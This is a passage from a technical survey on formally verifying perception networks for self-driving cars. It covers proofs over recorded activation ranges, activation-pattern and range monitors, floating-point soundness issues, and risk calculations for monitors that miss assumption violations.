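The mistakes are less likely to coincide if the classifier reads the image directly. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* uses a separate "specification network" that reads the raw pixels. For example, a property might require the car's network to brake whenever the specification network detects a stop sign. The paper recommends training the two networks on different data, and preferably with different architectures, to avoid systematic errors.

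With a specification network, the verifier can no longer skip the early layers. It has to analyse both networks starting from the pixels, so the experiments used very small networks and traffic-sign images shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. For every traffic-sign network tested, the verifier proved that whenever the specification network detected a particular sign, the main network recognised it too. A proof of this kind shows only that the two trained networks agree. For handwritten digits, the verifier found a counterexample in every case it finished.

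### What the Audi proof covered

The data for the Audi proof came from one segment of the A9 motorway in Germany, in varying weather and lanes. *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018), which describes the toolkit the team adapted for the proof, illustrates such variation with six photographs taken at one spot on the A9 near Munich. It classifies each photograph by weather, time of day, lane, curvature and road surface, which gives 72 possible combinations, so six photographs can cover at most 8.3% of them.

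With more attributes, covering every combination soon becomes impossible, so the toolkit can count pairs of conditions instead, such as "night and wet". The six photographs contain 32 of the 57 possible pairs. The program also calculates which photograph would add the most new pairs, here one of a right bend on a cloudy night, in the inner lane, on a dry road. Missing pairs matter because the monitor's recorded ranges come entirely from the data. If nobody has collected images of wet roads at night, the monitor may raise alarms whenever the car drives on a wet road at night.

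Using ranges recorded from the A9 data, Cheng and colleagues proved, under the assumptions above, that the network never suggests steering to the far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead in the same situation. They suspect the main reason is the network itself, which may suggest steering straight on some right bends. The proof may also have failed because the recorded region still contains vectors that no image produces. The second property also leaves much less room for error, since the correct output on a gentle bend is close to straight ahead, while far left is badly wrong on any right bend.

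The proved property is fairly modest, because it does not rule out driving straight on at a bend, which would also take the car off the road. Cheng and colleagues show that such a proof is possible on a network developed by a carmaker, but they give no layer sizes, solving times or alarm rates for the Audi network. Without the alarm rates, it is unclear how often the car would have to rely on its fallback.

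The team could not express some conditions. Their classifier for "there is traffic in an adjacent lane" performed almost at chance. They think this is because a network with a large input and a small output discards whatever it doesn't need for the output, so little trace of the neighbouring traffic remained by the late layers. Without a working classifier, the verifier can't prove anything about images with traffic alongside. Engineers can still look for counterexamples by collecting more data or making small deliberate changes to images. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, raise a related concern about checks confined to one layer, since simple visual concepts may appear mainly in earlier layers and fade in later ones.

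Cutting the network at a late layer leaves a tail small enough for a solver to verify, but the activations there retain less information about the scene. Cutting earlier would preserve more of that information but require monitoring more neurons and verifying more layers.

The monitor also lacks any information that the front discards. If the front discards all information about the neighbouring lane, a lorry swerving towards the car from that lane might leave every activation within its usual range. The monitor would then accept the image, and the theorem would correctly apply to it. The same thing happened with the missing line breaks in the GPS program.

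### When the envelope has to grow

Ranges recorded from a finite set of images are likely to be too narrow. Suppose a car is driving in its intended conditions, but one neuron slightly exceeds its recorded maximum and the monitor raises an alarm. Engineers can widen the range, but the existing proof covers only the old region, and redoing the whole proof may take a long time. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, give conditions under which most of the old proof remains usable.

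The method starts from the intermediate results of a layer-by-layer proof. For each layer, the verifier has stored a set that contains every value the layer can produce from the original region. It has also shown that each layer maps the previous layer's set into its own, and that the last set contains only safe outputs. If the first two layers map the enlarged region into the set stored for layer 2, the existing proof already covers the remaining layers, so the verifier only needs to re-examine the first two.

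In one example, a small network has two inputs between −1 and 1, and the stored bound for a neuron in the second layer is 12. The engineers then raise the upper limit of both inputs to 1.1. Simple interval arithmetic gives a new bound of 12.4, which is too high to reuse the proof. But this calculation adds the peak values of two earlier neurons that can't peak together, because one peaks when the first input is high and the second is low, and the other peaks in the opposite case. An exact solver finds that the true maximum is 6.2, which is below 12, so the old proof also covers the enlarged region.

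If the enlarged region does not fit into the stored set at layer 2, the verifier can continue through the later layers until the region fits into the stored set at one of them. Cheng and Yan also describe a test that skips the layers and uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. If this constant is 100 and every added input lies within 0.02 of an old one, each new output is within 2 of an old one. Old outputs between 1 and 8 then give new outputs between −1 and 10, which is within a safe range of −10 to 10.

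They tried the idea on a one-tenth-scale model car that follows a lane using a camera. Its network turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into one number, the horizontal position of the next waypoint. They cut the network after its convolutional layers, which extract features from the image, and recorded the range of each activation there, with a margin. As the car drove around the track, they widened a range whenever an image produced an activation outside it, and afterwards they verified the tail again.

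The new proofs took these percentages of the time that the original ones needed:

| New proof | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After widening the ranges | 5.27% | 0.72% | 0.16% | 1.34% |
| After retraining the tail | 37.52% | 4.19% | 4.68% | 8.52% |

After widening, the check took between about 1/19 and 1/600 of the original time. Retraining saved less, even though its figures assume that the parts of the proof run in parallel and count only the slowest part. These results come from four cases with one small car. The savings also depend on how loose the original bounds were, because a proof that only just succeeded would leave little room for a larger region.

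In the retraining tests, Cheng and Yan kept the convolutional layers fixed. If engineers retrain the front instead, the proof about the tail remains valid because it does not involve the front. But the recorded ranges may no longer fit the new front's activations, so the monitor could raise many more alarms. A classifier such as h would also need retraining, since the same activations may no longer indicate a right bend.

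Other methods of reusing proofs suit different changes. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, store combinations of "on" and "off" neurons that the verifier has already ruled out. They prove that these remain ruled out when the new region lies inside the old one, and reusing them made verification up to 1.9 times as fast. This could help engineers who add difference constraints after a proof with a plain box has failed. It doesn't help when the envelope grows, because combinations that were impossible before may become possible. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) deals with changes to the network itself, and starts the new proof from the old proof's division into cases.

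Because repeating the proof takes little computation, engineers may want to widen the ranges after every alarm. This is reasonable on a closed track, where every image belongs to the intended conditions. On a public road, an alarm might equally come from a dirty lens or a flooded lane, so someone has to decide which images to add. If engineers add them all, the theorem remains true as long as the new proof succeeds, but the monitor gradually stops reacting to unusual conditions it might have caught.

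## What do activation-pattern monitors record, and how many errors do they catch?

The proof about Audi's network covers every image whose activations lie in the recorded ranges, but it doesn't show how often the network is wrong on images that the monitor accepts. Researchers have mostly studied that question using monitors without proofs, on networks that classify small images. One of the first such monitors records only whether each neuron is on or off, which is less information than a range.

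### Recording which neurons are on

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor that records which neurons are on in a ReLU layer close to the output. A neuron counts as on if its value is above zero, so a layer of 40 neurons gives a pattern of 40 ones and zeros. After training, the network runs on the training images again, and the monitor stores the pattern of each correctly classified image under its class. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm if a new image's pattern isn't among those stored for the class the network has chosen.

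Forty neurons allow about a trillion patterns, so an ordinary image may well produce one that no training image did. Cheng and colleagues therefore enlarge each stored set using the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two patterns differ. Their example has three neurons and one stored pattern, 001. Letting each bit in turn take either value adds 101, 011 and 000, the three patterns at distance 1. Repeating the procedure adds every remaining pattern except 110, so the monitor would then accept seven of the eight possible patterns. With 40 neurons, a set containing one stored pattern grows to 41 patterns within distance 1 and 821 within distance 2.

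The program stores these sets as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs of yes-or-no questions about individual bits. Looking up a pattern takes at most one question per neuron, no matter how many patterns the set contains. The diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons, so for larger layers the monitor can check just the neurons that most influence the chosen class's score and ignore the rest.

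### Errors caught on digits and traffic signs

The first test used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The network misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. Cheng and colleagues report how many images the monitor flagged and what share of those the network had got wrong, and the share of errors caught follows from these figures. At distance 0, the monitor flagged 7.66% of images and 10.70% of those were errors, so the flagged errors made up 0.82% of all images. That is 69% of the 1.19%. The last three columns below come from the same kind of calculation:

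| Distance | Images flagged | Errors among flagged images | Share of all errors caught | Correctly classified images flagged | Error rate among accepted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% | 6.9% | 0.40% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% | 1.6% | 0.77% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 16% | 0.4% | 1.01% |

Cheng and colleagues point out that at distance 2 the monitor raises no alarm on 99.4% of images, and that nearly a third of its alarms are real errors. The network is about 27 times as likely to misclassify a flagged image as an average one. But the monitor misses five out of six errors, and the error rate among the images it accepts is 1.01%, not much below the network's 1.19% without the monitor. At distance 0, the error rate among accepted images is about a third of the network's overall rate, but the monitor flags one image in 13.

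The second test used German traffic signs, with a monitor for the stop sign only and 21 of the layer's 84 neurons. Going from distance 0 to distance 3 reduced the flagged images from 32.92% to 4.58%, while the share of errors among them rose from 10.13% to 54.54%. Enlargement cost much less here. Flagged errors fell only from 3.3% to 2.5% of the images, whereas flagged correct images fell from about 30% to 2%. The share of errors caught doesn't follow from these figures, because the reported error rate of 3.27% is for all 43 kinds of sign. (Flagged errors alone exceed it at distance 0, so the percentages must refer to a different set of images.)

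The paper describes the monitor as giving a "sure guarantee", in contrast to the probabilistic guarantees of statistical methods. An alarm means that no correctly classified training image of the predicted class produced this pattern or one within the chosen distance, whatever distribution the inputs come from. The network may still be right, as it was in about two thirds of alarms on MNIST at distance 2. There is no guarantee for an accepted image. Its pattern may have been accepted only because it was within the chosen distance of a recorded one, and even an identical pattern can come from a very different image.

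A monitor's alarm rate may be more useful than any single alarm. If a monitor that normally flags 0.6% of images starts flagging 5%, developers have good reason to think that conditions have changed and that the network needs new training data.

### Ranges as a test for unfamiliar classes

A classifier assigns every input to one of the classes it was trained on, even if the input belongs to none of them, and its confidence doesn't reliably reveal such inputs. In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues gave a digit classifier 10,000 pictures of clothing, and it assigned a probability of at least 95% to some digit for about 4,000 of them.

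Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling's *Outside the Box* (2019), developed independently of the Audi work, also uses recorded ranges to detect such novel inputs. For each class, the program draws a box around each cluster of activations from correctly classified training images. The monitor accepts an image only if its activations fall in one of the boxes for the predicted class. In a small example with two neurons, the first class's box runs from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. The second class's box runs from 0.3 to 0.52 and from 0.45 to 0.51. Activations of (0.2, 0.4) set off an alarm whichever class the network predicts, while (0.02, 0.3) sets one off only if the network predicts the second class.

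Henzinger and colleagues created novel inputs by training networks on some of the classes in a data set and testing them on all of its classes. Their monitor never rejects an image used to build its boxes. They also prove that every alarm is genuine if the boxes have "converged", meaning that no further image of a known class would enlarge them. No finite data set can establish convergence for real images, so they simulated it by enlarging the boxes to include the test images of the known classes. This necessarily eliminated false alarms, because the test used the same images, but it often barely changed detection of the novel classes, which is the more informative result.

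Ranges also take little memory, since each box stores only two numbers per neuron. Checking 10,000 MNIST images against boxes in four layers took about 2 seconds, while checking on-off patterns in a single layer of 40 neurons took 17 seconds. For a layer of 84 neurons, the decision diagram for on-off patterns filled all 8 GB of memory before it was complete. Building the boxes took 8 seconds, compared with 48 for the patterns, but the boxes also required about 159 seconds of clustering.

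Difference constraints, which made some of the proofs about Audi's network possible, were less useful for detection. Henzinger and colleagues tried recording the sums and differences of every pair of neurons in one layer, but plain boxes in four layers detected more novel digits, raised fewer false alarms and ran about 60 times faster. A detector can use evidence from any layer, whereas a proof about the tail of a network needs a tight region in the layer where the tail begins.

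### How finely to divide the boxes

The number of clusters strongly affects what a range monitor accepts. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, measure this by dividing the single box around all the data into a grid and counting the cells that each cluster's smaller box touches. In one example with five points and a grid of 25 cells, the boxes for two clusters touch 4 and 3 cells, so their coverage is 7/25, or 28%. The count is coarse, since the two boxes fill only 12.5% of the area, but a program can estimate it in high dimensions and use it to compare different numbers of clusters.

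The monitor also records boxes for the training images that the network got wrong. It returns "accept" for an image whose activations lie only in a box of correct examples, "uncertain" if they also lie in a box of errors, and "reject" if they lie outside every correct box. Another example shows how clustering changes these verdicts. The network assigns six training images to class 1, four of them correctly. The correct ones form two clusters, near (0.15, 0.11) and (0.74, 0.66), and the two errors lie between them. With a box around each cluster, the monitor rejects a new image that produces (0.58, 0.56), because the point falls outside both. A single box around all four correct images would contain that point as well as the whole box of errors, and the monitor would accept the image.

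Wu and colleagues built 480 monitors for an MNIST network, one for each combination of ten digits, four layers and twelve clustering settings. They tested them on 10,000 images of digits and 10,000 of clothing. False alarms were rare, but misses were very common because the boxes around the clusters were too coarse in most settings. Smaller clusters reduced the misses for some digits, but the clustering setting made no difference for 3, 5, 6 and 9. Clusters can also be too small, since the box for a single-image cluster accepts only that image's exact activations.

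The boxes of errors were built from little data. This network classified 99.76% of its 60,000 training images correctly, which leaves about 144 errors, or about 14 per digit. The best layer to monitor was the output layer for MNIST but usually the fourth from last for clothing images. According to the paper, there is no known general rule for choosing it.

### A proof that limits false alarms

On a laboratory race track, small changes in the lighting were enough to set off monitors while the model car was driving in its intended conditions. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, dealt with this by using verification methods to build the monitor itself. For each training image, the program considers every input that differs from it by at most Δ in each value, and computes bounds on the activations that any of these inputs can produce. The monitor's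 range for a neuron then runs from the lowest of all these lower bounds to the highest of the upper bounds. (The same method works if the small changes occur at an intermediate layer instead of the input.)

On-off patterns need a third symbol, "don't care". If a neuron's bounds for some training image are 0.2 and 0.5, the neuron is certainly on, but if they are −0.1 and 0.3, it could be on or off, so the program stores "don't care" in that position. The pattern 1, don't care, don't care, 0 stands for four ordinary patterns.

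The theorem guarantees that an image within Δ of any training image never sets off the monitor. This guarantee about the detector covers only one kind of false alarm. It doesn't limit misses, and widening the envelope can only add to them. On the track, the method reduced false alarms from 0.62% of images to 0.125%, while detection of unfamiliar conditions, such as darkness, a construction site and ice on the track, stayed roughly the same. Some other monitors had no false alarms but rarely raised an alarm for any image.

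Even a false-alarm rate of 0.125% is too high for a car that brakes at every alarm. In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues use 10 images per second as a realistic rate for a driving system. At that frame rate, evenly spaced false alarms would come every 16 seconds at 0.62% and every 80 seconds at 0.125%.

### Patterns as the assumption in a proof

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) uses a pattern as the assumption of a theorem, whereas the work described so far uses patterns only as evidence that an input is unusual. The theorem is that every input that produces a given pattern gets a given class. Each pattern extends over all the network's hidden layers and lists some neurons that must be on and some that must be off, leaving the rest free. The proof covers the whole network from the pixels onwards, unlike the Audi proof, which left out the front of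 the network. A monitor can check the assumption on every run by comparing the neurons with the list.

Fixing neurons also makes the verifier's work easier, because it no longer has to consider both states of each one.

To find a pattern for a digit, a program counts how often each neuron is on over all the training images of that digit. At an agreement level of 99%, a neuron joins the pattern if at least 99% of the images have it in the same state. Lowering the level admits more neurons, which makes the pattern stricter, so fewer images match it. Adding up the paper's counts for the ten digits gives these totals for the 10,000 MNIST test images:

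| Agreement level | Images matching their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 97.5% | 208 |
| 99% | 78.2% | 24 |
| 95% | 29.2% | 1 |
| 90% | 7.8% | 0 |

For the digit 1, the verifier proved that any input matching the 99% pattern gets the label 1, even if the input is noise or a picture of a coat. That pattern matched 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%. The 100% pattern matched 99% of them but was too loose for the proof to succeed. Even among images within 0.2 per pixel of one particular 1, the verifier could rule out only two of the nine wrong labels.

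Geng and colleagues also checked whether an input can match the patterns of two different digits. They proved that none can at the 99% level, but at the 100% level they could construct such an input for every pair of digits.

The theorem guarantees only the network's label, which may not match the digit in the picture. At runtime, the network has produced its label by the time the monitor has read the pattern, so the theorem adds no information about that image. It is useful because it identifies, before deployment, a large region in which the label cannot change. We have to assume that the inputs in that region really are ones, and test images give an estimate of how often that is true. For the digit 1 the evidence is good, since no test image of another digit matched the 99% pattern. Zero in 959 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3% if new images resemble the test set.

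The method worked less well on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, where no pattern existed at the 100% level. Geng and colleagues combined stricter patterns with a limit on how far each pixel could move from a given photograph, and checked one wrong label per photograph. They chose seven photographs for which the verification contest's usual proof was known to fail at a pixel limit of 0.012. The verifier succeeded on six of the seven at the 90% level, and on three when the pixel limit was ten times as large.

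### Dropping the neurons that the proof doesn't need

A 99% pattern contains every neuron on which the training images agree, whether or not it matters for the label. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, remove the unnecessary ones. Their simplest program frees one neuron at a time and runs the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, the neuron stays free, and otherwise it goes back into the pattern. The result is minimal in the sense that freeing any further neuron would make the proof fail. (In practice, the program also keeps a neuron if the verifier exceeds five minutes.)

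They used an MNIST network with 1,024 hidden neurons and reported three digits in detail:

| Digit | Neurons in pattern, before and after | Test images covered, before and after | Verifier runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 751, 480 | 71.5%, 98.8% | 751 |
| 1 | 745, 491 | 70.1%, 98.6% | 745 |
| 4 | 712, 506 | 75.2%, 97.5% | 712 |

By comparison, proofs about the neighbourhoods of individual images covered none of the test images, even when each pixel could change by 0.2. The starting figure for the digit 1, 70.1%, is lower than the 84% in the 2022 paper, although both used the 99% level and the same type of network.

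Freeing neurons in random groups took only 25 to 33 runs and still covered 93% to 94% of the test images. A faster method starts from images the network misclassified. If such an image differs from the pattern in just one neuron, that neuron has to stay in the pattern, because freeing it would make the image match. This method took 15 to 21 runs and covered 81% to 86% of the test images.

This is a clear improvement on the 100% patterns of 2022, which covered nearly everything but were too loose to verify. But the coarser patterns have a drawback if they also serve as a runtime monitor. Geng and colleagues estimate that the regions grew by factors of between a million and a billion, and much of the added space must consist of inputs that look like no digit. The proof guarantees that the network gives these inputs a digit's label, and the monitor accepts them. The largest region on which the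 network provably answers "1" is the set of all inputs on which it answers "1". If the theorem assumed only that an input was in that set, it would be trivially true and the monitor would be useless.

### Larger networks

Nearly all of these results come from networks with at most a few thousand neurons and images of 32 by 32 pixels or smaller. Geng and colleagues also estimated patterns for VGG-19, a much larger network for ordinary photographs, using the 8,192 neurons in its fully connected layers. The verifier couldn't handle a network of that size, so these patterns are unproven. Each pattern matched about 40% of the training images of its class. The patterns rejected every image in a test with standard attacks meant to change the network's label, but an attacker can also craft inputs that a monitor accepts.

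Monitoring without a proof has scaled better. The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes a 2023 on-off monitor that makes large layers practical. It stores the patterns as plain arrays instead of decision diagrams and uses a graphics processor to compare a new pattern with all of them at once.

Range monitors need a different change, because checking many hard limits produces too many false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 values, and an ordinary new image has a 0.1% chance of falling outside the range for each one. If these chances were independent, 63% of ordinary images would set off an alarm. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) therefore count how many values lie outside their ranges, take the lowest count over all the boxes for the predicted class, and raise an alarm only if that count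 exceeds a chosen threshold. For convolutional layers, where each channel applies one filter across the whole image, they record each channel's minimum, its maximum and the fraction of positions where it is on. This prevents alarms caused merely by an object moving within the picture.

They tested this on networks including ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two vision transformers. The results below are for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Each result is the chance that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one, so guessing would give 50%. "Distant" images include digits and textures, while "similar" images are photographs of other kinds of objects.

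| Monitored layers | CIFAR-10, distant | CIFAR-10, similar | CIFAR-100, distant | CIFAR-100, similar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last hidden layer only | 92.52% | 90.04% | 83.48% | 79.62% |
| With late convolutional layers added | 94.47% | 90.67% | 88.03% | 77.45% |

Extra layers help with images that are very different from the training data, but for similar images they make little difference or make detection worse. With a hundred classes, the monitor ranks a familiar and an unfamiliar image in the wrong order for more than one pair in five. These figures are not comparable with the 69%, 37% and 16% for MNIST, because they measure how well the scores separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones, not how many of the network's errors an alarm would catch.

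Scoring also means that the monitor can accept inputs a proof doesn't cover. In the earlier two-neuron example, the tail computed y = 2a − b, and the proof relied on the ranges of a, b and their difference. If the difference goes unchecked, a monitor that tolerates one violation would accept a vector with a in range and an enormous b, which could put y far below zero. To cover everything such a monitor accepts, a verifier would have to repeat the proof for every possible choice of violated ranges. With 512 neurons and two permitted violations, that means 130,816 proofs, one for each pair. Yahiaoui and colleagues also rescale most of the recorded values by their overall size, which gives the accepted region curved boundaries, whereas the Audi proof depended on linear constraints.

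## What does the combined system guarantee when the detector can miss?

At a Hamming distance of 2, the monitor for handwritten digits accepted five out of six of the network's errors. Poor detection like this doesn't weaken a safety guarantee if the proof assumes exactly the condition that the monitor computes. But a proof that assumes something about the road or the weather doesn't cover inputs that violate the assumption and get past the monitor.

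### When the monitor computes the assumption

As in the Audi proof, every image the monitor accepts has the property, because the verifier has proved it for the whole envelope. This argument doesn't depend on probabilities, training data or the type of image, so it applies to noise and pictures of clothing as well as roads. The monitor can be very bad at recognising unfamiliar images, but as long as it computes its own condition correctly, the system always either satisfies the guarantee or raises an alarm, which is the contract Sokolsky and colleagues describe.

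Engineers use the same argument for control systems without neural networks. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of safety rules for self-driving cars, explains a method called ModelPlex. An offline proof shows that if a system starts in a suitable state, every state its model can reach is safe. At runtime, a monitor checks whether the model allows the step from one measured state to the next. If the model allows it, the proof covers the new state too.

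Suppose the model assumes that full braking reduces a car's speed by at least 5 metres per second every second. If the car slows from 20 to 14 metres per second in one second, the monitor accepts the step. If it slows only to 18, the monitor raises an alarm, without needing any information about ice on the road. According to *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), the system is safe if the monitor's formula is true for the current measurements and control choices. The paper also notes that the monitor detects departures from the model through their physical effects, so in this example the car is already sliding when the monitor raises the alarm.

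ModelPlex works with quantities such as speed and position, so the proved property can be "no collision". Proofs about a perception network usually concern its output, which is less directly related to passengers' safety. Suppose a verifier has proved that a network places the next waypoint within one metre of the car's current course for every activation vector in the envelope. The car then reaches a flooded stretch of road. The water is smooth and grey, and the activations fall within the ranges recorded on dry asphalt, so the monitor accepts the image. The network places the waypoint 20 centimetres to the left, which is within the proved bound but leads the car into the water.

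The image satisfies the assumption in the proof, so it isn't a miss, and neither the verifier nor the monitor has made an error. Engineers need a separate argument that an output in the permitted range is safe. That argument might be easy to make if the range only has to prevent sudden swerves, but no fixed range of waypoints is right for both a dry road and a flooded one.

A more specific property has to refer to the road, so it needs a learned substitute for the road feature, such as the classifier for right bends in the Audi proof, and that substitute can be wrong. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends monitors that check meaningful descriptions of the situation instead of raw activations. Such descriptions are easier to interpret, but the component that produces them can also be wrong. The guarantee also does not establish whether the fallback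 is safe after an alarm.

### Does the deployed network match the proof?

The argument also requires the network in the car to be the one the verifier analysed. A trained network can exist as a Python program, an exported file and code for a particular graphics processor, and its behaviour may change slightly with each conversion. *TorchLean* (2026) describes a system that uses a single definition of the network for both execution and verification, so that a proof about one version isn't applied to another.

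The deployed network's arithmetic can also differ from the verifier's, because most verifiers treat the network as a function on real numbers, but computers round. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1, because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1. The result can also depend on the order of additions, which can change between machines or even between runs. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks with hidden behaviour that depends on such details. Every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed networks' outputs correctly. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't solve this, because the deployed network still rounds.

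These were deliberate attacks, and ordinary networks seem much less affected. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines a program that certifies that no image within a certain distance of a test image gets a different label. For three normally trained networks, a search at the usual distances found no false certificates. Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled the effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in single precision it multiplies the rounding errors by about a million. The program still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and at least 24 of those certificates were false. The same change to a network trained on colour photographs produced at least 370 false certificates, or 7.9%. Murray's certifier adds a bound on rounding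 errors and rejects all of these.

Rounding should matter even less for a proof that starts at a hidden layer. The proof covers every activation vector in the envelope, however the early layers computed it, so only rounding in the remaining layers can invalidate the result. If the proof leaves a margin between the possible outputs and the forbidden ones, ordinary rounding errors won't produce a forbidden output. But the monitor and the remaining layers must use the same activation values. If a separate processor recomputes them for the monitor, the monitor may accept a slightly different vector from the one the network uses.

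### When the monitor only estimates the assumption

Suppose the proof assumes the network locates obstacles to within half a metre. The monitor can't measure that error, so it checks for indirect evidence, such as a blurred image. Li and colleagues state the general case as an implication: if the guarantee holds for the model, and the assumption holds for the model and the real system together, then the guarantee holds for the real system. When the assumption is false, the implication is still true but no longer supports any conclusion about the car. So if the monitor misses an input where the error exceeds half a metre, the proof doesn't show that the car is safe on that input, though it may be.

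How often a violated assumption leads to harm depends on the assumption. Ruchkin and colleagues tested two simulated systems, an underpowered car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill in time and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. When the assumptions failed, the car still succeeded 18% of the time, and the vehicle stayed within its permitted distance 6% of the time. These figures are low partly because the method needs assumptions whose failure usually leads to a safety failure. If a proof assumes much more than the system needs to stay safe, most violations will be harmless.

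A monitor can also report how likely the assumption is to hold, which can give a lower bound on the probability of safety. Suppose the verifier has proved that the system is safe whenever the assumption holds, and the monitor never overstates the assumption's probability by more than e. Ruchkin and colleagues prove that the reported probability then exceeds the probability of safety by at most e, because safety is at least as likely as the assumption. If e is 3 percentage points and the monitor reports 95%, the chance of safety is at least 92%.

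The theorem's usefulness depends on the value of e. Each system tested had two assumptions, and one method multiplied the confidence in each. In the worst range of reported values, the product overstated the chance of safety by an average of about 18 percentage points for both systems. With an error that large, a reported 95% chance of safety would really be 77%. A more cautious calibration eliminated the overstatement for the underwater vehicle but barely changed it for the car.

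### The risk per input

For a monitor that simply accepts or rejects, the overall risk follows from a few rates. Let q be the share of inputs that violate the assumption, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate. Every input falls into one of four groups:

| | Monitor accepts | Monitor raises an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumption violated | q·m | q·(1 − m) |
| Assumption satisfied | (1 − q)·(1 − f) | (1 − q)·f |

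Accepted inputs that satisfy the assumption have the proved property, so for now we can count their risk as zero. Let h be the chance of harm when the monitor misses a violation, and r the chance that the fallback fails after an alarm. Then

risk per input = q·m·h + (alarm rate)·r,

where the alarm rate is the sum of the two groups on the right, q·(1 − m) + (1 − q)·f.

In an invented but plausible example, one input in 1,000 violates the assumption, the monitor misses 5% of those violations, and one miss in five causes harm. Missed violations then cause harm on 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.00001 of inputs, or 10 in a million. If the false-alarm rate is 1%, the monitor raises an alarm on about 1.09% of inputs. A fallback that fails once in 1,000 alarms adds about 11 in a million, for a total of about 21 in a million.

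It is natural to try to improve on this with a stricter detector. Suppose one lowers the miss rate to 1% but raises the false-alarm rate to 10%. The table compares both with having no detector and with a detector that rejects everything:

| Detector | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Risk from misses, per million inputs | Risk from alarms, per million inputs | Total, per million inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
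| None | 100% | 0% | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Moderate | 5% | 1% | 10 | 11 | 21 |
| Strict | 1% | 10% | 2 | 101 | 103 |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 100% | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The strict detector misses a fifth as many violations, but the total risk is about five times as high. Violations are rare, so nearly all the extra alarms come from inputs the network would have handled safely, and each alarm risks a fallback failure. With these error rates, the strict detector is better only if the fallback fails less than about once in 11,000 alarms, or if more than about 1.1% of inputs violate the assumption.

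Besides making a detector stricter, engineers can sometimes reduce misses by giving the monitor better information. For the GPS program that lost most of its points without an alarm, Sokolsky and colleagues suggest ending the data stream with the number of points it should contain, so that the monitor could detect the loss by counting.

The formula leaves out harm on accepted inputs that satisfy the assumption. With the moderate detector, these make up about 98.9% of all inputs. If one in 10,000 of them leads to harm because the proved property doesn't ensure safety there, this adds about 99 harmful cases per million inputs, almost five times the other two terms together. Choosing a property that matters for safety may therefore reduce the risk more than improving the detector.

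Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, analyse a very similar cost calculation and derive the best possible rule for accepting inputs. They distinguish in-distribution from OOD inputs, but the same mathematics works for inputs that satisfy or violate an assumption. Let g(x) be the probability of input x among violating inputs divided by its probability among satisfying ones. If the network makes no mistakes when the assumption holds, the rule in the notation above is to accept x when

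(h − r) · q/(1 − q) · g(x) ≤ r.

With the numbers above, the monitor should accept an input unless it is more than about five times as likely among violating inputs as among satisfying ones. If 1% of inputs violated the assumption instead of 0.1%, the limit on this ratio would fall to about 0.5. So with the same network, the same image can be worth accepting in one place and rejecting in another. The rule is optimal only for someone who knows q and both probability distributions, and nobody has a complete description of the inputs that might violate an assumption.

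### Why a benchmark can't supply the numbers

A miss rate from a benchmark applies only to that benchmark's mixture of unfamiliar images. Suppose a detector misses 1% of foggy images and 40% of images with strong glare. On a benchmark with nine foggy images for every image with glare, the miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%. On a sunny route with nine images with glare for every foggy image, the same detector misses 36.1%.

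The value of h also changes with the mixture, because it is an average over the missed inputs. Suppose half of a detector's misses are slightly dark images that never cause harm. If its developers train it to catch all of these, the miss rate halves but h doubles, so q·m·h stays the same. A high h can also mean that the detector tends to fail on the same inputs as the network. The value of q depends on where and when the car drives, and counting violations requires someone to find out afterwards which inputs violated the assumption.

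The false-alarm rate is easier to control, because it concerns inputs that satisfy the assumption. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that collects evidence against a learned barrier function while the system runs. If the function meets the condition under test, the chance of a false alarm during a run stays below a chosen limit, no matter when the run ends. This limit doesn't apply to misses. A small violation might not produce enough evidence before the run ends, and how often that happens depends on the size of the violations.

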